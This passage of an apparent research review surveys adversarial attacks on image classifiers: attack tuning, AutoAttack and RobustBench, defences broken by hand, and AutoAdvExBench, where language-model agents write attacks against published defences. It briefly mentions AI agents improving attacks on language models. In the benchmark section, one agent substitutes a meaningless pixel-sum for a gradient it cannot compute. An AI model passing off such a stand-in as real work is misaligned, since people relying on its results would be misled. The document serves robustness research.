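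Adding distance and time ranks slow and fast attacks on one scale, but θ has no natural value because the two have no common unit. A faster graphics card would change the ranking at any θ above zero. It seems safer to plot quality against time and let readers choose, as Brendel and colleagues did when they plotted quality against the number of queries.

### Rankings that do not carry over

With this score, Sheatsley and colleagues could ask whether an attack that does well in one setting does well in another. They used seven datasets:

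| Dataset | Task | Features |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | detecting network intrusions | 41 |
| Phishing | detecting phishing websites | 48 |
| UNSW-NB15 | detecting network intrusions | 48 |
| CIC-MalMem-2022 | detecting malware from memory dumps | 58 |
| MNIST | recognising handwritten digits | 784 |
| Fashion-MNIST | recognising clothes | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | recognising objects in photographs | 3,072 |

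For each dataset, they ranked all 576 attacks against an ordinary model and against one trained on adversarial examples from PGD. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other.

Attack rankings carried over fairly well between threat models with the same norm, but badly between norms. How well they carried over between datasets depended on the norm. For ℓ0, rankings mostly held across all the datasets. For ℓ∞, they held almost perfectly between the two sets of small greyscale images and between the two intrusion datasets, but less well between the image sets and the intrusion datasets.

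Rankings on CIFAR-10 did not match those on any other dataset under any norm. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10's larger number of features. But the CIFAR-10 network was also far deeper than the others, with about a dozen convolutional layers compared with two in the MNIST network, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of depth from that of the number of features.

Adversarial training changed the rankings most on image data. In the MNIST test with ℓ2 and time not counted, the ten best attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. A random reshuffling would have put their median rank around 288, so the attacks that did best on the undefended model were worse than a random choice on the defended one. This is the most extreme case the study reports, and rankings on other data changed less, but it is a strong reason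 not to choose an attack by its results on undefended models.

### Which parts helped, and when

To find out why rankings change, Sheatsley and colleagues tested 1,690 statements of the form "Adam is better than plain gradient steps when the dataset is MNIST". For each statement, they paired attacks that differ only in the part being compared, and calculated the percentage of pairs in which the attack with the first-named part scored better. They call this percentage the effect size, and 50% means the choice of part makes no difference.

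| Claim | Condition | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain steps beat FAB's optimiser | MNIST | 99% |
| Adam beats FAB's optimiser | MNIST | 99% |
| No loss beats DLR | NSL-KDD | 93% |
| DeepFool's pixel weighting beats JSMA's | Fashion-MNIST | 66% |
| Cross-entropy beats the Carlini-Wagner loss | no change of variables | 61% |

About 90% of the claims passed a strict test of statistical significance. Change of variables lost all 86 significant comparisons that involved it. Adam won about half of the 503 comparisons between optimisers, more than any other optimiser, even though it made PGD worse in the MNIST test above. A random start won 51 of its 83 comparisons.

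The results for the loss functions are harder to believe. Using no loss won 224 of 472 comparisons, cross-entropy won 161 and the Carlini-Wagner loss won the remaining 87, which leaves DLR with no wins. Yet DLR was part of the best combinations on MNIST for both ℓ0 and ℓ2.

One cause is how Sheatsley and colleagues adapted the DLR loss to datasets with only two labels. DLR needs at least three, so they replaced the third-largest logit with the second-largest. This makes the loss −1 for every correctly classified input and +1 for every other one, so its gradient is zero and can't guide an attack. DLR was therefore bound to do badly on any two-label dataset, such as Phishing, whose labels are "phishing" and "legitimate".

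That cannot explain the CIFAR-10 results, because CIFAR-10 has ten labels. Cross-entropy beat DLR in only 51% of pairs on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, but in 96% on the adversarially trained one. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy did well there because the model was trained against PGD with that same loss. However, Croce and Hein found that DLR or the margin loss usually beat cross-entropy on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models.

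The settings may explain the difference. Sheatsley and colleagues describe no separate tuning for the 576 combinations, and a step size that suits cross-entropy with plain gradient steps may not suit DLR with Adam. A component can therefore do worse either because it is weaker or because the default settings do not suit it. The very small p-values do not distinguish between these explanations. They come from comparing many pairs of attacks on a few small networks, so they are strong evidence only about those networks with those settings.

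### Tuning one attack automatically

The next step is to tune each combination before comparing it with the others. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) does this for FMN, the minimum-norm attack that grows and shrinks a radius around the image. It makes FMN's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule interchangeable and uses a program to choose among them for each target model. An earlier version, *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023), left FMN's rule for the radius unchanged because the rule adjusts only a single number. The 2024 version drops the rule's initial estimate of the distance to the boundary, an estimate that could require an extra gradient computation when the attack uses a different loss. In preliminary tests, the estimate made the first steps more efficient but hardly changed the final result.

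The search covers three losses (cross-entropy, margin loss and DLR) and three optimisers (plain gradient descent, Adam and a variant called AdaMax). Plain gradient descent can use either of two schedules, while the others adjust their own steps, giving 3 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 12 configurations. Each also has numerical settings, such as an initial step size between 8/255 and 10.

For each configuration, the program first tries eight settings spread across the allowed ranges. It then fits a statistical model that predicts the median size of the adversarial changes from the settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program uses the model to pick the next setting, favouring those where the predicted size is small or very uncertain, and updates the model with the result. It does this 24 times, making 32 trials in total.

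One trial ran FMN for 200 steps on 128 images and took about 7.5 seconds. The 32 trials for one configuration took 263 seconds, so all 12 configurations would take about 53 minutes at that rate. The search has to be repeated for every new model.

Mura and colleagues tested the result under ℓ∞ on nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 images not used for tuning. At ε = 8/255, the original FMN left an average of 68.1% of images correctly classified. The configuration that ranked first in tuning reduced this to 65.5%. APGD, which needs no tuning, reduced it to 65.7% with the better of its two versions on each model.

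So tuning FMN for most of an hour brought it from clearly worse than APGD to about level with it. Mura and colleagues report beating APGD on seven of the nine models, but that count uses whichever of their top three configurations did best on the test images. The top-ranked configuration won on four models, tied on one and lost on four. Its wins included all three ImageNet models, by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

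The effect of tuning can be separated from the choice of loss on three of the CIFAR-10 models, because the top three combinations of parts included both the original, which uses the margin loss, and the same combination with DLR. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Original FMN | Margin loss, tuned | DLR, tuned | Better APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-106-16 | 68.0 | 66.1 | 65.7 | 66.1 |
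| ResNet-152 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 63.5 | 60.9 | 59.6 | 61.0 |

Most of the gain came without changing the loss. Tuning accounts for only part of it, because the rebuilt FMN also uses the sign of the gradient, whereas the original rescales the gradient to a fixed length. Switching the loss to DLR added 0.3 to 1.3 points. All nine top-ranked CIFAR-10 configurations use DLR, which won no comparisons in the study of 576 attacks. But the margin loss ranked first on two of the three ImageNet models.

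The best settings may lie outside the ranges that were searched. For one ImageNet model, the step size, momentum and another setting all ended at the top of their allowed ranges, and several CIFAR-10 configurations ended at the smallest allowed step size.

Mura and colleagues also compared running times. Tuned FMN produced a whole robustness curve in about 5 seconds on 128 images, while APGD with a five-step search over ε took 18 to 20 seconds. FMN's time excludes tuning, which took 263 seconds for one configuration. Someone attacking thousands of images can spread the tuning time over all of them, but for a few hundred images APGD would be quicker.

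### Searching for a sequence of attacks

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, ran whole attacks one after another instead of building one attack from parts. Each attack starts from the image the previous one produced. If the combined change exceeds ε, the program clips or rescales it before the next attack begins. The idea is for one attack to bring the image close to the decision boundary and another to push it across.

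For ℓ∞, each position in the sequence could hold one of six attacks or be left empty. Each of these seven options was combined with one of eight perturbation bounds and one of eight numbers of steps, giving 7 × 8 × 8 = 448 choices per position. A sequence of three therefore has 448³, or about 90 million, possibilities. The search used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best sequences, then mixes and alters them. It favored sequences that gave low robust accuracy with few gradient computations.

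The search took three GPU-days on 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images. These are the results on 10,000 test images for a network trained with PGD examples. AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's fixed combination of two versions of APGD, FAB and a query-based attack.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|
| Best single attack in the pool | 50.12% | 900 |
| Best parallel combination | 49.58% | 800 |
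| AutoAttack | 49.25% | 4,850 |
| Best sequence | 49.18% | 800 |

The best sequence broke only seven more images than AutoAttack, but it used about a sixth of the computation. Mao and colleagues then used the same sequence on six other CIFAR-10 defences without searching again. It beat AutoAttack on all of them, by 0.1 points or less on three and by 0.28 to 0.68 points on the others. A fresh search for each model gained only another 0.1 points on average. On two ImageNet defences, the same sequence beat AutoAttack by 1.7 and 2.1 points.

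The winning sequence ran MultiTargeted twice and then an attack with the margin loss. MultiTargeted, an already published attack, was also the best single attack in the pool, so it accounted for much of the sequence's strength. Mao and colleagues found that combining MI-FGSM with PGD helped little, because the two work in nearly the same way.

Most sequences were weak. When Mao and colleagues tried 100 at random, the best left 52.09% robust accuracy, which made it weaker than MultiTargeted, a single attack from 2019. Two more sophisticated search methods took five GPU-days each and reached 51.44% and 50.02%. Recombining strong attacks therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger one, and a poor search can take days and still find a weaker attack than MultiTargeted alone.

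The best parts also changed with the threat model. For transfer, the search chose weaker attacks such as FGSM and MI-FGSM, presumably because the strongest white-box attacks fit the surrogate model too closely.

Mao and colleagues' most dramatic result is for attacks with no norm bound. Two defences kept nearly 100% accuracy under individual corruptions, such as fog, but fell to around zero under sequences of them. This comparison is less fair, because two layers of fog plus noise change a picture more than one layer of fog does, and no common bound limits the total change.

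### Searching for an attack on an unfamiliar defence

Fixed attacks are most likely to fail on an unusual defence, such as one that masks its gradients. When they fail, specialists design an adaptive attack by hand. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 published defences this way and concluded that designing such attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all 13.

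In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) argued that adaptive attacks consist of reusable building blocks that a program can search through. As Sheatsley and colleagues describe the method, it builds a stand-in for the defended model, then picks a basic attack such as FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner and pairs it with a loss and extras such as random starts. At each stage, it greedily keeps whatever works best.

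Yao and colleagues tested both AutoAttack and the attacks they discovered on 24 defences. On 10 of them, the discovered attacks produced between 3.0% and 50.8% additional adversarial examples compared with AutoAttack. On the other 14, they were about as strong or slightly stronger. The largest of these gains is much larger than any achieved by tuning FMN or chaining attacks on adversarially trained models. This would make sense if AutoAttack already finds nearly all the adversarial examples it could on ordinary adversarially trained models but misses more on unusual defences.

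Mura and colleagues, who offer a rival method, object that the search may waste computation because it doesn't filter out weak candidates efficiently. They also object that it doesn't tune the numerical settings of the attacks it tries. Some candidates may therefore have lost only because their default settings were bad.

Yao and colleagues showed that a search can beat a fixed attack, which is compatible with the view of Tramèr and colleagues that breaking some defences requires an idea nobody has put into the search. A specialist can read a defence's code, notice an odd component and invent a way around it, whereas a program can do this only if somebody has already supplied the right building block. A fair test would give the program and the specialists the same new defences and compare their results, including the hours each side spent.

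### What counts as a new attack

Recombination also works well outside image classification. In the 2026 study *Claudini*, AI agents with access to earlier attacks on language models improved on them mostly by recombining and retuning their parts.

If this is how most improvements come about, a new combination with a better score is weak evidence of a new idea. A researcher can assemble hundreds of combinations in one program, and some will beat the known attacks on any given model. In the MNIST test, 68 unnamed combinations beat Carlini-Wagner. That result wouldn't justify a paper on each, especially since the ranking could reverse on an adversarially trained model.

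A stricter test is to swap the new part into existing attacks, tune both versions equally and see whether the new part still helps. DLR did help, though modestly, on the three CIFAR-10 models where tuned FMN was run with each loss. A new attack could also be worth adding if it breaks images that a well-tuned set of older attacks misses, even if its own success rate is low. Both tests require authors to put as much effort into tuning the old attacks as their own, which programs such as HO-FMN make much easier than it used to be.

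Recombining attacks has not replaced inventing new ones, because every search described here used parts that people had already designed. No search over the Carlini-Wagner penalty weight could have produced DDN, which removes the weight. σ-zero's smooth count of changed pixels was also a new part, and σ-zero led AttackBench's ℓ0 ranking on CIFAR-10 by 13 points. Nobody has shown how much of that lead would remain if a program tuned the competing attacks for an hour.

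## Re-tests of published defences with several attacks

When researchers propose a defence, they publish its robust accuracy. An attack is useful if it shows that this figure is too high. It can do this by breaking images that the defence's designers thought were safe, even if other attacks do better on average.

### From lists of attacks to one figure

Papers on defences often list the error rate under each attack separately. Goodfellow gives the example of a model with an error rate of 1% without an attack, and 3%, 11% and 99% under three different attacks. A real attacker would pick the third attack, but someone skimming these figures might conclude that the defence works against most attacks. Reporting only the highest error rate avoids this mistake, though Goodfellow prefers bundling, which takes the worst result across the attacks for each input.

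He sees one good use for the separate figures. If a model withstands gradient-based attacks but not transfer attacks, its gradients are probably masked.

In his own demonstration of bundling, he attacked an MNIST network under an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3 with a short PGD run (40 steps of 0.1), a long one (1,000 steps of 0.04) and uniform noise, which he included as a precaution against gradient masking. The bundle was only slightly stronger than the long run alone, and adding more random starts made it stronger. The small gain is unsurprising because similar attacks tend to fail on the same inputs, and a bundle gains most from attacks that fail for different reasons.

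### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein chose the four members of AutoAttack with this in mind:

| Member | What it looks for | Why it may work when others fail |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | the highest loss within ε | – |
| APGD with the DLR loss | the highest loss within ε | large logits do not flatten the loss |
| FAB | the smallest change that flips the label | it has no step size, and rescaling the logits does not affect it |
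| Square Attack | the highest loss within ε | it uses no gradients |

Square Attack is a random search that recolours randomly placed squares in the image and keeps a change only if the loss rises. It needs the model's scores but not its gradients, so masked gradients don't directly hinder it. It is usually weaker than a gradient-based attack when the gradients are useful.

The four attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. If a model gets 9,000 images right and the first attack breaks 4,000 of them, the second runs on the remaining 5,000. This gives the same per-input worst case as running every attack on every image, with less computation.

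AutoAttack's settings are fixed, with 100 iterations for each run of a gradient-based member and up to 5,000 queries for Square Attack, so the user chooses only the model, the norm and ε. This helps because the people who run the test often designed the defence, and they have little reason to search for a better step size once PGD has given them a high robust accuracy.

Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than published in all cases but one. Four published methods on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, have a robust accuracy of 1.35% or less under AutoAttack, barely better than an undefended network.

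The k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) defence shows what Square Attack, the fourth member, can add. In each layer of the network, k-WTA sets all but the k largest activations to zero, so a tiny change to the input can switch many of them on or off. The output can therefore change abruptly, which makes the gradient at one point a poor guide to the output nearby. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, found that Square Attack had lowered the figure by more than ten points after the gradient-based members had finished. Restarting Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once lowered robust accuracy further, to 7.4%. AutoAttack had therefore found about three quarters of the known error in the original claim.

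Such cases are rare among the models that RobustBench accepts. After testing k-WTA, Croce and colleagues programmed AutoAttack to print a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points. In 2021, k-WTA was the only entry with this warning, although the current leaderboard lists this check as unknown for many older entries. So on most models, the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack seem to account for nearly all of the correction. Croce and Hein's experiments with PGD suggest that much of the improvement came from replacing the cross-entropy loss.

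### What RobustBench accepts

RobustBench made AutoAttack the standard test for new defences. Its organisers run the test independently of the defence's designers, with an ℓ∞ bound of ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. To be included, a defence needs a public paper, and its designers must share the trained model with the organisers but don't have to make it public.

The leaderboard excludes three kinds of model:

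- Models whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, for example because they round the input to a few levels. Gradient-based attacks cannot start on these, and attacks without gradients are usually weaker.
- Models with a random component. They can give different labels for the same image, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes. The randomness also makes gradient estimates noisy.
- Models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Computing gradients through that process is very difficult or very expensive.

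Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. They admit that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, and say they will remove them if somebody develops a reliable standard test. Because of the exclusions, AutoAttack's good record on RobustBench comes from models that suit it, and is weak evidence of how it would do on the excluded defences.

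### Where AutoAttack's figure is too high

RobustBench lists each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack alongside its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest from any evaluation RobustBench has accepted. In April 2026, the ℓ∞ leaderboard for CIFAR-10 had 99 entries, including one undefended network. The two figures differed for 16 of the 99 entries.

For 11 of those 16, the gap was between 0.01 and 0.13 points, or 1 to 13 images out of 10,000. All 11 are residual networks from three papers on adversarial training whose evaluations used both MultiTargeted and AutoAttack. Extra gradient-based searching found very few additional adversarial examples on these networks.

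The next table lists the other five entries. Three of them add a component to a model that has its own leaderboard entry, and the second column gives the best known figure for that model alone. All figures are robust accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | Model alone | AutoAttack | Best known | What lowered the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-WTA | – | 18.50 | 7.40 | 30 restarts of Square Attack and one run of APGD |
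| Stable Neural ODE | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 | transfer from the model without the component |
| MeanSparse, smaller model | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, larger model | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 | APGD with BPDA |
| MixedNUTS | – | 70.08 | 69.71 | the designers' own adaptive test |

A neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation. MeanSparse makes the internal features of an already trained network sparser around their average values. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs such a component normally when computing the output but replaces it with a smoother function when computing the gradient.

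In all three cases with a known starting model, adding the component raised AutoAttack's figure, but a better attack then brought the figure below that for the model alone. The apparent gain in robustness has therefore disappeared, though this doesn't prove that the components do harm, because the figure for the model alone is also only an upper bound. Using the best known figures instead of AutoAttack's moves the larger MeanSparse model from first to second on the leaderboard and the neural ODE from fifth to sixteenth.

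The entries with tiny gaps are ordinary networks made robust by training, while most entries with large gaps have a component that changes how gradients pass through the model. RobustBench marks k-WTA and the neural ODE as potentially unreliable, but the automatic warning missed both MeanSparse models. The warning relies on Square Attack doing better than the gradient-based attacks, so it can miss a component that hinders both kinds of attack.

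For the 83 entries without a gap, the equal figures may only mean that nobody has submitted a stronger attack. The entry for the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group shows 44.04% in both columns, although Tashiro and colleagues had reported 44.00% for PGD with ODI in 2020, a difference of four images. Because so many people have attacked this network, the small difference suggests that AutoAttack comes very close to the best that known methods can do.

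### When the order of defences depends on the test

A leaderboard gives each defence one score at one ε. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) tested how much the ranking of defences depends on such choices. They ran 15 attacks on eight CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models, and plotted robust accuracy against ε and against the number of iterations or queries.

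Their main example compares two kinds of adversarial training. PGD-AT is the method of Mądry's group, and TRADES adds a term to the training loss that penalises the model when a small change to an image alters its output. TRADES was more robust than PGD-AT at ε = 0.05 but less robust at ε = 0.15. This shows that TRADES is not more robust at every bound, but it has little bearing on claims about the usual bound of 8/255, because 0.15 is almost five times as large.

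Their results at a fixed ε of 8/255 contain larger reversals. The table adds two defences that don't use adversarial training. RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions, and ADP, the Ensemble Diversity defence, trains several networks to make different errors. NES and NATTACK are query-based attacks. The figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 images still classified correctly.

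| Defence | FGSM | BIM | NES | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 60.9 | 56.8 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| PGD-AT | 56.0 | 48.3 | 65.5 | 48.6 |
| RSE | 29.0 | 23.5 | 79.7 | 48.6 |
| ADP | 56.0 | 12.2 | 12.1 | 2.4 |

ADP ties with PGD-AT under FGSM but is 36 points behind it under BIM. RSE is the best of the four under NES but much worse than the adversarially trained models under BIM. Dong and colleagues attribute RSE's high score under NES to its random predictions, which spoil the gradient estimates NES makes from its queries. Someone who tested only with NES would choose RSE, which is the wrong defence against an attacker who can compute gradients.

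Keeping only the lowest figure in each row removes most of these reversals and ranks TRADES first, PGD-AT second, RSE third and ADP last. This is the argument for taking the worst case over several attacks. It does not resolve the reversal between ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.15, for which Dong and colleagues recommend using the whole robustness curve.

Croce and colleagues complain that Dong and colleagues' benchmark left out some of the best attacks and defences, and that in a few cases it gave a higher robust accuracy than the original papers. The figures for TRADES support the complaint about attacks. The lowest robust accuracy Dong and colleagues report for it under ℓ∞ attacks is 55.8%, while AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of what appears to be the same network to 53.08%, at a very slightly smaller ε.

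### Thirteen defences broken by hand

Tramèr and colleagues studied 13 defences one at a time, whereas an ensemble such as AutoAttack applies the same attacks to every model. They took the defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and chose each to illustrate a different idea. They say that they did not choose them according to whether the attacks succeeded. Almost all 13 original papers already included a test with an adaptive attack.

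The next table gives the accuracy under the new attacks and, where Tramèr and colleagues state it, the accuracy before the new attack. The values of ε differ between rows, so the rows should not be compared.

| Defence | How it works | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-WTA | keeps only the largest activations | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | rejects inputs whose logits react unusually to noise | – | 0% |
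| Generative classifiers | model how images of each label arise, and reject unusual scores | – | 1% |
| Sparse Fourier transform | compresses the image before classifying it | – | no better than undefended |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | trains with a different loss | – | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | combine many two-label classifiers | 57% | 5% |
| Ensemble Diversity | trains several networks to differ | 48% | 0% |
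| EMPIR | takes a vote of networks with different numerical precision | – | 1.5% |
| Temporal Dependency | compares transcripts of part and all of a recording | – | attack always succeeds |
| Mixup Inference | averages predictions over blends with other images | 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | – | 15% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | has a separate detector for each label | 30% | 11% |
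| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | checks the reaction to noise and the distance to the boundary | – | under 1% |

ME-Net's 15% seems to be real robustness, since removing its pre-processing did not improve the attack. Mixup Inference kept 43.9%, but the adversarially trained network underneath it already had 42.5%. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all 13 defences. The designers of 12 replied and confirmed that the attacks worked.

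Breaking Ensemble Diversity took more patience than ingenuity. Its designers had tried several attacks, but these were closely related to PGD and ran for only ten small steps. Tripling PGD's step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running it for 250 steps reduced accuracy to 10%, and repeating it three times on each image reduced it to 7%. BB, which follows the decision boundary, then succeeded on the remaining images. A program with enough time could have gone through the same stages.

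The Odds are Odd took more thought to attack. This defence adds random noise to an input and measures how much the logits change. On a normal image they change little. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, so noise easily alters the result. PGD tends to push an image so far into the wrong class that noise affects it less than it affects a normal image. The detector therefore flags both kinds of adversarial example, the first because the logits change too much and the second because they change too little.

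Tramèr and colleagues got around this by choosing a normal image x* from another class and searching for a change that gives the attacked image x′ the same logits z:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x*)‖₂² with x′ within ε of the original

The attacked image then gets the wrong label and also reacts to noise much as a normal image does. This attack reduced accuracy to 17% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. When the attack also averaged over the defence's random noise, accuracy fell to 0%. AutoAttack could not have reproduced this attack with any settings, because it optimises only for a wrong label, not for passing the detector as well.

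The attack that broke k-WTA shows how much computation a specialist may be willing to use. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps, using a smoothed gradient estimated from 20,000 small random changes to the input. If they drew new changes at every step, they evaluated the model two million times per image, compared with the 5,000 queries that AutoAttack allows Square Attack.

### Can a program do this work?

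Tramèr and colleagues have good evidence that no single strategy would have broken all the defences they tested. The attack that broke Ensemble Diversity, for example, would not have got past the detector in The Odds are Odd. AutoAttack's results on four of the same defences support this, since it succeeded only partly on two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. Many of the other defences, such as those that reject suspicious inputs, are outside AutoAttack's scope.

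Tramèr and colleagues support their stronger claim, that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", with an informal rule that for any proposed attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. The rule is plausible for a fixed list of attacks, but it doesn't follow for a program that reads the defence's code and writes a new attack in response, as a specialist does. They also say that they needed no new techniques, only well-known tools chosen and adjusted with care, which makes automation sound less hopeless. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper on defences for language models, points out that part of the work has always been automatic, since simple algorithms such as PGD break image defences far more effectively than any person could. People have contributed by choosing what PGD should optimise.

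Two of the researchers behind the 13 breaks later helped build a test of the stronger claim. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language models the code of published defences and asked them to write working attacks. They narrowed about 612,000 papers down to 211 suitable defence papers with public code, but could get the code to run for only 46, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 tidy versions of known defences from an online course on evaluating robustness. An attack counted as a success if it cut the defended model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unmodified images.

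The language models worked as agents that could read and write files and run code. They had to complete four steps in order: run the defence, make it possible to compute gradients through it, attack it with FGSM, and extend that attack to PGD. The table shows how many of the 51 implementations each model had taken through each step as of March 2025.

| Step | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
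|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the defence | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Compute gradients | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| FGSM | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| PGD | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

The best agent broke 11 of the 51 defences, or about 21%. A later version of the study (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, July 2025) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4, which broke 30%. Together, the agents in a set broke 37% of the published implementations and 87% of the tidy ones, counting a defence as broken if any one of them broke it.

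The 37% supports Tramèr and colleagues less than it first appears to, because many of the failures were in software engineering. Half of the best agent's failures in March came at the first step, before it had attacked anything. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, an old machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version does not have. The 87% on tidy code comes closer to measuring whether a program can devise an attack, although the course had been public since 2020 and the models may have seen discussions of its exercises in training.

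Some failures did come from the attack itself. In one case the agent could not compute a gradient, so it wrote a substitute that returned the sum of the pixel values, which is useless for finding adversarial examples. The agents never worked out how to repair misleading gradients, which is the part of the job that Tramèr and colleagues said needed a person.

Because an attack must halve a model's accuracy to succeed, a score of 100% is also unlikely for anyone. Mądry's network classifies 87.14% of unmodified images correctly, and AutoAttack reduces this to 44.04%. That is just over half the original accuracy, so AutoAttack would not count as having broken the network. The benchmark includes at least one defence that, like Mądry's, is based on adversarial training. But halving a model's accuracy is a much lower bar than the near-total breaks that Tramèr and colleagues achieved on most of the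 13 defences they tested.

The scores rose from 21% for the best single agent to 30% in four months. The models tested date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do. The claim "cannot be automated" still looks right for fixed attacks in 2020, but by July 2025 it was already doubtful as a prediction about every future program.

### One standard test or an attack for each defence

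Tramèr and colleagues want designers to concentrate on adaptive attacks and move results from existing attacks to an appendix. They worry that designers will come to build defences that pass a standard test, which can happen without anyone cheating. A researcher might try 20 versions of a new component and publish the one with the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Some versions will score well because they make the model more robust and others because they happen to interfere with APGD, and selecting by score favours both. The MeanSparse and neural ODE results fit this pattern, although the leaderboard doesn't show how the designers chose these defences.

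Croce and colleagues share the worry, so they exclude the types of model whose robustness the test is most likely to overestimate, print a warning when Square Attack does suspiciously well, and invite anyone to submit a stronger attack. Only the third measure caught MeanSparse, but it depends on someone taking the trouble to submit an attack. An earlier project, RobustML, relied entirely on volunteers to test defences, and Croce and colleagues say that the volunteers did so too rarely to give a complete picture.

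The 13 broken defences are the best argument for a standard test. Nearly all of their designers had written an adaptive attack, and every one of those attacks was too weak. An attack designed for one defence is only as good as the effort behind it, which readers can't easily judge. With AutoAttack, they at least know what the designers ran. Tramèr and colleagues reply that designers should learn to write better adaptive attacks, and they published their full reasoning for each defence, including failed hypotheses, to show how. They also warn against copying their attacks as templates, so designers can't easily turn the lesson into a routine.

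How well AutoAttack measures robustness depends on the defence. When researchers added MultiTargeted to AutoAttack on the 11 adversarially trained networks, measured robust accuracy fell by at most 0.13 points. A specialist might still find a stronger attack, but these networks have no unusual component to exploit. On the three models with an added MeanSparse or neural ODE component, AutoAttack overestimated robustness by 2 to 7 points, more than the component had seemed to add.

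## Audits of attack code and of flawed evaluations

Researchers compare attacks by name, but they run programs with particular settings, and two programs that share a name can give very different results. A faulty program usually makes the model look more robust than it is, because it finds fewer adversarial examples. A fault can also make an attack look too strong, for instance by letting a change exceed ε, but anyone can detect this by measuring the changed images.

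### The same attack in different libraries

AttackBench tested many attacks in several versions. The table shows the best and worst versions of four attacks on AttackBench's undefended CIFAR-10 network under ℓ2. It lists each version's optimality score and its success rate with unlimited ε.

| Attack | Best version | Score | Success | Worst version | Score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
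| Carlini-Wagner | AdvLib | 96.0 | 100% | TorchAttacks | 65.3 | 100% |
| FMN | original | 97.6 | 99.6% | Foolbox | 66.2 | 100% |
| BIM | Foolbox | 97.4 | 100% | ART | 34.2 | 93% |
| PGD | ART | 96.1 | 100% | DeepRobust | 51.4 | 21.1% |

The fault in DeepRobust's PGD can be detected from its success rate, but the weakness of TorchAttacks' Carlini-Wagner and Foolbox's FMN cannot, because both broke every image, though with larger changes than necessary. TorchAttacks' Carlini-Wagner probably stopped too early, since it made only 201 forward passes, compared with 999 for AdvLib's version. Foolbox's FMN still did badly with 938 passes.

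A library can implement one attack well and another badly, so choosing a good library doesn't solve the problem. ART has the best implementation of PGD but the worst of BIM, and Foolbox has the best of BIM but the worst of FMN. Yet Foolbox's FMN matched the original almost exactly under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, so code that works for one norm may still be poor for another.

Some implementations are correct but use more backward passes than necessary. Cinà and colleagues found versions of Carlini-Wagner and FAB that compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them, which takes two backward passes. Computing the gradient of the difference directly takes one. Without a limit on passes, the attack would only be slower, but under AttackBench's limit it has to take fewer steps.

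Cinà and colleagues attribute the low score of ART's APGD under ℓ1 to its five restarts. That explanation is probably incomplete, and they report no run of ART's version with a single restart. On the undefended network, ART's APGD trailed the original by 84 points under ℓ1 (12 against 96) but by only 2 under ℓ2 (95.8 against 97.9). The original's ℓ1 entry is APGD-ℓ1, a version that Croce and Hein developed for this norm, while ART's is listed as plain APGD, so part of the ℓ1 gap may come from comparing two different algorithms.

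The same goes for the two versions of APGD that were almost 60 points apart on ImageNet. Learning how much the default loss matters would require running each version with both losses.

Batch size can also affect how an attack runs. When Cinà and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images one at a time under ℓ∞, they listed TorchAttacks' APGD with the original and AdvLib versions as giving similar results, with a score of 98.5. In their main runs, with 128 images per batch, the TorchAttacks version made one forward pass and no backward passes. They don't explain the difference.

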